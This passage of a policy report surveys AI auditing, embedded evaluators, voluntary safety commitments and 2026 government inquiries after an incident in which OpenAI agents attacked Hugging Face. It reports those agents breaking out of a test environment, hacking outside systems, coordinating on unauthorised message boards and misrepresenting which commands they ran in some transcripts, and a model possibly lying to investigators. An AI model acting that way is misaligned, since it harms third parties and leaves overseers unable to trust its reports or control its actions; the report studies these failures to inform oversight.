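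Six days was still too short for the investigators to read all the records. Most were very long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report, and it limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The private version contained more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR was allowed to tell readers whether the redactions mattered, and it said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted.

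METR also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. This concern influenced judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. The possibility of losing future access therefore affected the report, even though OpenAI is not known to have made any threat.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and study the training data.

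### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Tests of one model or one incident leave much of a company unexamined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would also cover security, internal use of models and how the company makes safety decisions. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

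Readers have less reason to trust an audit's result when the auditors accepted more information without checking it. The proposal therefore sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
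| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on company statements and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and verify more claims directly | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Gather enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

OpenAI says it monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools. To check this, an AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor on systems OpenAI chose. At AAL-2, the auditor might also study the logs and ask engineers about exceptions. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that OpenAI wasn't running unmonitored models on computers it hadn't disclosed.

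Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Some contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work under such a scheme. That is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but these organisations also know from experience what testers lack.

The proposal also includes legal protection, known as a safe harbour, for good-faith safety research and auditing. A researcher who tests a public model for weaknesses may have to ask it for forbidden help, which can breach the terms of service. The company could then close her account or sue her. Brundage and colleagues ask developers and policymakers to provide the protection if auditors follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", so the protection should not cover careless testing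 that hurts someone.

A developer could offer some of this protection immediately by promising not to sue or ban such researchers. But it could later withdraw the promise, which would not bind prosecutors or other companies anyway, so only legislation could protect researchers from them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

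That month Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic announced a deeper arrangement with METR on 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

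Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with a team of six independent evaluators as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The evaluators must not share what they learn, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds its models' designs from them because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

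METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks later. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing secrets that could help other developers advance. It had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the "narrowly defined" redactions it had announced in October, though this assessment may have had separate terms. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much of the case they must take on trust.

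Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The arrangement with Faculty was still at an early stage in October.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on the terms that Mowshowitz quotes or describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

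| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact supporting evidence |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run; the scope of a second assessment was not yet agreed |
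| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public findings on models that stay inside the company |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI offers some of the internal resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models. Apollo's access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information for security, commercial or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

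The evaluators don't have access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

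An employee who wants to warn Apollo about a skipped test therefore has to let her employer know. OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers that autumn may also deter her. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

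Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it breaks Altman's promise. He also objects that none of the four initial assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce may come closer to checking this in early 2027, when it hopes to study how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also says evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the list. Even so, evaluators have much less access to information and staff than an employee does.

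### Auditors in state law

These arrangements are voluntary, but states have begun to legislate on auditing, including California with two measures from 2025. Early versions of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report auditors' misconduct.

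On 9 September 2026, California enacted the first state law setting rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. OpenAI declared its support at about the time the governor's office announced the signing.

The two original approaches create different incentives. A company will want a certificate that protects it in court, but it may look for the most lenient certifier. A register makes it easier to identify a bad auditor but gives a developer no reason to hire a good one.

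Illinois's SB 315 addresses that last problem by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Annual audits work better for things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release or how staff report concerns, than for models. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so an audit completed that August would have covered none of them. Brundage and colleagues propose adding reviews after major releases and serious incidents, along with automated monitoring.

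### Choosing and paying the auditor

Critics doubt that an auditor can be independent if the company chooses and pays it. The company has reason to avoid auditors who might embarrass it, and an auditor who wants more work has reason to be lenient.

Refusing payment solves part of the problem. METR does not need fees from developers because it can raise money elsewhere, and its *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in six months. It still needs access, and has admitted that this influences its judgement, but it does publish criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. Anthropic's tolerance of criticism proves little about other developers, but METR's need for access clearly hasn't stopped it from criticising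 a developer. It is unclear whether donations could pay for yearly audits of every large developer.

Another remedy is to restrict conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor.

Anthropic's choice of evaluators shows why such rules are needed. The company says evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two firms already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Disclosing these ties lets readers treat Accenture's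 findings with more caution, but Accenture still has a reason to keep its business partner happy.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body that oversees auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so a lenient auditor would risk losing all its clients, not just one. Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, though, so auditors still have an incentive to be lenient even if they can be punished for bad audits.

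Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The two arrangements differ greatly because a bank cannot choose its examiners, limit their questions or send them away. The federal agency that oversees national banks gets most of its budget from fees on them, but its examiners can still be independent because a bank cannot withhold the fee if it dislikes their findings. An AI regulator could charge developers in the same way and assign the auditors itself.

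## Whether developers keep their voluntary commitments

Safety frameworks, early access for government testers and embedded evaluators all began as promises that companies could abandon without paying a fine. The most thorough study of whether companies keep such promises covers the eight commitments they began making to the White House in July 2023.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that signed. For the promise to protect model weights, for example, they asked whether a company stores the weights securely, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

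Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all, and gave a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 (about 76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. The researchers used only material the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

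OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The table gives the averages for six of the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score, percent | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for AI-generated images and sound | 92 | Half the companies made no such models and mostly got full marks for that reason; the rest averaged 84 |
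| Public reporting | 64 | All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Information sharing | 53 | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every listed risk |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34 | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protection of model weights | 17 or 23 | At least ten companies scored zero |

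The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues give both. The difference matches the score of one company, Palantir, which they list among the companies with zero but give full marks in their results table. Protection of weights ranks last on either figure.

Companies did best on commitments that required little sacrifice. A developer has a commercial reason to publish what its model can do, and much less reason to publish a safety evaluation that might put customers off. But this does not explain every result. Half the companies scored zero on paying outsiders to report flaws, even though doing so is cheap for a large company and works only if people know about it.

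The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes technical guidance on meeting such commitments. But its members also included most of the largest developers, which had more models and more staff to document them.

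### A missing practice or missing evidence

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which is different from finding that it broke one. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored badly because it had not published what it did.

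This matters most for securing model weights, the commitment with the lowest score. A company that describes how it guards its weights may help a thief, so even a careful company has good reason to say little. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a government-backed review of research, cites what appears to be the same study as showing that companies had the "lowest commitment" to securing model weights. The scores show only that companies publish very little about it.

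The method can also be too generous, because it relies on the companies' own statements. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anything, since a company may have done the same work without signing.

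A company could remove much of the doubt about its commitments by listing them all and stating which it has kept, which it has not, and which it has kept but must withhold details about. An outside auditor could then check the claims that lack details. If the commitment is to protect model weights, the auditor might confirm, without revealing how the defences work, that the company has a programme to detect insider threats, that only staff who need access to the weights have it, and that an independent party has recently tested the defences by trying to break in.

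Wang and colleagues similarly propose that each company report, six months after signing, what it did and what it changed. They praise Anthropic for a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions, though they do not treat the page as proof that the company kept its commitments.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, doubts that disclosure is enough for the most advanced models, because they can recognise a test and change their behaviour. This is a serious problem for promises that a model will behave safely, but a smaller one for promises about what people will do. An auditor can establish whether a company hired outside red-teamers and how long they worked, even if the model changed its behaviour during their tests.

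### The Seoul deadline

The commitments companies made at the AI Seoul Summit are easier to check because they had a deadline. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That summit opened on 10 February 2025. The signatories included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and the largest American developers. Four more companies joined later.

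Each company also promised to set thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The companies' earlier commitments to the White House included nothing as drastic.

Lists kept by METR show who had published. The table combines copies of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from March and December 2025.

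| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published between March and December 2025 | Nvidia |
| Published something related, but no full framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

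The paper on China counts eight failures among the twenty signatories, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung are also counted as failures. One of the frameworks METR listed in March 2025 was still a draft.

Nvidia has a better excuse than most, because it was not among the original 16 signatories and the UK government added the later ones to its page only three days before the deadline. Inflection was one of the original 16. Its co-founder Reid Hoffman called the commitments "a crucial step forward" in the official announcement, but the company had still published nothing 19 months later.

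Publishing on time was also the easiest part of the promise. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the 16 original signatories had not met every part of it, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group named Meta and xAI, which had published documents, and Mistral, which had not. A company could fail by missing one component, so the finding does not mean that most frameworks were worthless. But it is consistent with the vague limits on risk that Stelling and colleagues found in the published frameworks later that year, and without a clear limit nobody can say that a company has crossed it and must stop.

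### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic went further than most developers when it pledged, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (first published in September 2023), to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

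Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model's safeguards need three more months of work, and a rival is one month behind. The new policy would allow Anthropic to continue, whereas the old pledge would have required it to stop.

The argument for the exception is that a pause by one company may achieve little. If Anthropic stopped for three months, the rival would take the lead after one, and the world would face much the same danger, possibly from a company with weaker safeguards. Anthropic would also lose customers and influence over the industry. This argument assumes that rivals would carry on. If they took the pause as a warning and slowed down too, it would achieve far more than a delay at one company.

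The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* praised Anthropic's comparatively detailed framework but recommended reversing part of version 3.0. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

The exception applies when competition gives a company a strong reason to continue, which is also when a pledge to pause is most useful. If every developer adopted the same exception, none would have to stop in a close race. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether Anthropic had applied it honestly, because they would need to know how good its rivals' unreleased models were.

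Companies can pause without having promised to, as OpenAI did when it halted part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But if a company has pledged in advance to pause under set conditions, employees and the public know when it ought to stop and can object if it does not.

Anthropic did not breach its policy by replacing it with a new version, and from then on people could hold the company only to that version. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since 2023, so anyone who accuses Anthropic of breaking its policy has to establish which version applied at the time of the alleged breach.

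The Seoul commitments are harder to reconcile with the change, because the promise not to develop or deploy a model above an intolerable level of risk made no exception for a close competitor. Anthropic could reply that it sets its own thresholds and has not crossed one, or that the Seoul text refers to the "evolving state of the science", but nobody has the authority to decide whether either reply is good enough.

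### The White House accord of September 2026

The next set of promises was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both the 2023 and Seoul commitments, did not sign it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out four layers of checks that each company agreed to put in place:

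- controls to monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, and to keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team to make sure those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them;
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the teams and auditors and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law later.

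In the 2023 commitments, companies promised to publish reports on their models. Under the accord, however, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the summary of terms includes no duty to publish the results. The accord could improve a company's conduct without giving outsiders a better way to check it.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. A company could comply by hiring either a demanding auditor or a lenient one. Because the accord accepts an "evaluator", Anthropic might argue that its arrangement with METR or Accenture already meets part of the requirement.

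Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' briefing *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The lack of enforcement was deliberate. At the signing, the vice president promoted the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

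The administration has nevertheless followed up, while the Biden administration did little public follow-up after 2023. In October, the current administration set up a working group on the accord under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Officials and the companies agreed on dates at their 3 December meeting.

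| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when they will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check than most earlier promises, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to audit against. The wording on board committees is also weaker than the rest, so a company that tried and failed to arrange a meeting would still have kept its word.

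The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian news report. They know best how their controls work, so they are well placed to write useful standards, but they also have an interest in writing standards they already meet.

### How a promise can become enforceable

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may still break a law. The table shows the main possibilities in the United States.

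| Route | What someone would have to prove | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection law | The company misled consumers about something that mattered to their decisions | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies |
| Securities law | The company misled investors about something important | Whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's employee agreements, not its safety promises |
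| Contract law | The promise was part of a binding agreement | No known case over the White House or Seoul commitments |
| State AI law | A large developer did not follow its own published framework | In force in California since January 2026; no penalty publicly known |

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and has long used it against companies that broke published promises about privacy. In 2014, for example, it settled a case against Snapchat, whose messages did not disappear as reliably as the company had claimed. The FTC could apply the same reasoning to a developer that advertised outside safety tests it had never commissioned.

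Most AI commitments are harder to enforce this way. A promise to "work toward" sharing information is neither true nor false, unlike a claim that experts tested a model last month. A claim must also matter to consumers, and someone choosing a chatbot may not care how well the company protects its model weights. Even when the FTC wins, a first case usually ends in an order to stop, with fines only if the company later disobeys. Its current investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices, but it may not be treating broken safety commitments as deception.

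States have their own consumer laws. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI may show how closely a court will examine a company's safety testing. It could also clarify the legal force of a voluntary promise, depending on which claims the court decides.

Under securities law, a company may not mislead investors about something important when it sells them shares, even if it is privately owned. To sue over a broken promise, investors would have to show that the company misled them when it made the promise, for instance because it never meant to keep it. That would be difficult with OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research, because the wording allowed several readings and the company could defend the least demanding one. Securities law also covers only the losses people suffer as investors. They might profit from rushed testing until something went wrong, and members of the public harmed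 by the model would have no claim as investors.

The public has even less recourse under contract law, because nobody gave the companies anything definite in return for the 2023 commitments. The same promise could be enforceable if a company made it in an agreement with a customer. The federal government could refuse to buy AI from a company unless it accepted the accord's controls as contract terms, and could then end the contract if the company ignored them. However, only the government could enforce those terms, and it might choose not to.

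California's SB 53 is the most direct way to enforce these commitments, because the state can seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own framework, and the state does not have to find a misled consumer or investor. A promise in the accord, such as having an outside auditor check the company's controls every year, becomes a legal duty under SB 53 only if the company also writes it into its framework.

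Developers can limit this effect in two ways. They can keep their more ambitious promises in a separate policy that they do not adopt as their framework under the law, or they can amend the framework before they depart from it. Suppose a framework says the company will pause training when a model passes a certain threshold. California could seek a fine if the company ignores this, but the company can legally carry on training if it first deletes the sentence and publishes its reasons.

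The Trump administration has also suggested using existing law. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he told another interviewer that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and that the government was considering mandatory reports of such incidents. This approach would punish companies for the harm, whether or not they had kept their promises to prevent it.

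### For and against voluntary commitments

Speed is the best argument for voluntary commitments. Seven companies agreed to the White House's terms in July 2023, more than two years before California passed SB 53. Congress still had not passed a general AI law by December 2026. The Seoul commitments also covered companies from China, the Middle East and Europe, which no single legislature could have done.

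Developers also know things about their models that legislators do not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue aims other than avoiding legal trouble. A rule written in 2023 might have required tests designed for chatbots and failed to cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A company can revise its own policy in a week, and sometimes it should, because some tests are bad and a legal requirement would not make them useful.

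Voluntary promises can also help legislators write laws. Before SB 53 made safety frameworks mandatory, legislators could see from companies' early voluntary frameworks what was feasible and where the companies had been vague.

But developers that are free to revise a bad rule can also drop one because it is burdensome. Competition makes this more likely, as Anthropic's change of policy shows, because a company that keeps a burdensome promise may fall behind one that doesn't. A law can reduce that disadvantage by imposing the same requirements on every developer it covers, but it can't eliminate it because foreign competitors may be outside its reach.

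When companies face no penalty for breaking a commitment, those that take it most seriously bear most of the burden. Mistral and Inflection suffered little visible harm from missing the Seoul deadline, while Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed frameworks that gave critics more to find fault with. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Legislators who think the company has acted may see less need for a law.

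Two weeks before the accord, 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), called recent voluntary promises of transparency a step forward, but added that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The organisations wanted mandatory independent audits, but the accord provides for independent audits without making them mandatory.

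Their letter makes a stronger case that voluntary promises are weak than that a binding standard would work. A government agency would need staff who understood the models, and it could set a standard too low or fail to enforce it. Wang and colleagues found little evidence on whether mandatory or voluntary AI policies work better, because most of these policies are so new. Mandatory reporting would at least help produce that evidence, since researchers could distinguish a company that had done nothing from one that had acted without reporting it.

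## Federal inquiries and bills in 2026

In 2024 senators mostly asked OpenAI for promises and descriptions. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress began asking for logs, internal messages and source code. Several of them also wrote bills that would require developers to provide such information without being asked, but none had become law by early December.

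### Senator Hawley's letter

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September 2026. As chairman of the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management he could open an official investigation, which the senators who wrote in 2024 could not do as individuals. His letter ran to six pages and contained 16 questions, with a deadline of 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, he wanted OpenAI to:

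- describe the test environment and explain how the agents got from it to the internet;
- identify every model involved;
- provide a complete timeline, with timestamps, from the first odd behaviour to the repairs;
- explain why it continued the tests after earlier signs of unauthorised activity;
- explain why outside auditors got only limited access to some records and models;
- give details of a second wave of attacks, on OpenAI's own systems.

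He also requested internal policies, training materials, source code, logs, communications and the agreements under which the auditors had worked. He asked about every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

The timeline could settle Hawley's main accusation. He wrote that OpenAI was "reckless" because it knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests go on. METR's investigation does not prove this because it did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour, though it noted that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The accusation is fair if the records show that a manager saw those boards in June and let the tests continue. If nobody looked until after the attack, OpenAI failed to monitor its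 agents properly.

Investigators would need to check even complete logs. METR found that agents had misrepresented which commands they had run in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsification was small in scale, but an investigator who relied on the logs alone could miss it.

Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the main model in the attack, an unreleased one that accounted for 95 percent of the agents' attack activity, and that the auditors had been unable to query it. METR had said that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what its report noted. Both statements may be true, because METR was studying how the agents behaved, while Hawley also wanted to know about the model and the people responsible for it.

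In a short public response, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI sent Hawley anything more by 1 October. He could not have issued a subpoena on his own, because his subcommittee is not one of the few Senate panels whose chair has that power.

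Two Democrats made their own requests that week. In a letter sent the same day as Hawley's, Richard Blumenthal wrote that the agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate their operations (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). He was also troubled by reports that changes at OpenAI had made GPT-6 Astra harder to audit and more prone to deception. Chris Van Hollen asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess OpenAI's models.

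### The House letters

House members had already tried to get OpenAI's logs, so Hawley had reason to expect difficulty. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security failures. They asked for OpenAI's internal logs of the breach by 24 August, and the company replied on 31 August.

Accounts of OpenAI's reply differ. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI provided some of the logs, but Rep. Casar wrote in a follow-up letter published by his office that OpenAI had "failed to release the logs". OpenAI had referred him to a conference presentation, a blog post and the reports by METR and Redwood. Casar objected that "providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release".

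He still found the reply useful, writing that it revealed significant security errors, including improper sandboxing, by OpenAI and in outside software it had relied on. In 2024, OpenAI had answered the senators nearly two weeks early. Two replies are too few to show a pattern, but collecting and reviewing logs takes longer than writing a promise, and disclosing them can embarrass a company more.

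On 15 September ten House members from both parties wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, asking them to take up AI legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The members said Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, and pointed out that OpenAI had not known for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face.

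The letter was not binding. Speaker Johnson, who largely controls what reaches the House floor, had said two days earlier that Congress could not rush AI legislation. He then cancelled the last day of votes before the election recess.

### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing the day before OpenAI's deadline. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that companies now rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems because agents do too much too quickly for people to supervise in detail. He urged companies and the government to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

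Hawley was more interested in liability. He argued that a company whose AI agent causes harm should have to pay, as the maker of any faulty product does. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let people sue the developers and operators of agents over hacking.

Liability can also produce disclosure. A person who sues a company can usually demand relevant documents before trial, and a judge can punish the company for withholding them. But this happens only after someone has been harmed, and the company may settle before the documents become public. Lawsuits would therefore be a poor way to learn about skipped tests that led to no harm.

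### Who can compel an answer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, two weeks after confirming that it was investigating them, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A civil investigative demand is a kind of subpoena that an agency can issue before it sues anyone. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply.

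The FTC wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, along with some marketing materials. It also plans to question the companies' top executives and later send demands to other organisations, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. CBS News reported that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress, but this is probably a mistake, since the agency takes testimony for its own investigations.

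The inquiry is about consumer protection, so some safety failures may fall outside it. The agency generally keeps what it collects confidential, but it can give the material to a congressional committee on request. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, and the president wants to protect the growth of the industry the agency is investigating. Neither fact shows that Ferguson would treat the companies leniently.

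States can also compel answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 30 September as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

| Who asked OpenAI | What they wanted | Could they compel it? | What is publicly known of the response |
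|---|---|---|---|
| Five senators, July 2024 | Mainly promises and descriptions | No | An early reply that left several questions partly answered |
| House members, August 2026 | Internal logs | No | A reply one week late, without the logs according to Casar |
| Hawley, September 2026 | 16 answers, with logs, code and messages | Not on his own | A statement pointing to OpenAI's published report |
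| California's attorney general, September 2026 | Information on several incidents | Yes, with a court's help | OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information |
| FTC, October 2026 | Documents on incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing | Yes, with a court's help | Nothing |

### The FRONTIER Act

A statute could require every large developer to provide such information, even if no incident has occurred. The most detailed House bill to attempt this is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced with Lori Trahan on 23 July. It grew out of a 269-page draft they released in June.

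Under the bill, companies that train the largest and most capable models would have to disclose details of those models and draw up plans for severe risks. They would also have to report safety incidents and let independent reviewers check their work (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties. A new under secretary of commerce would license the reviewers (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*), which would let the government exclude any who were too lenient.

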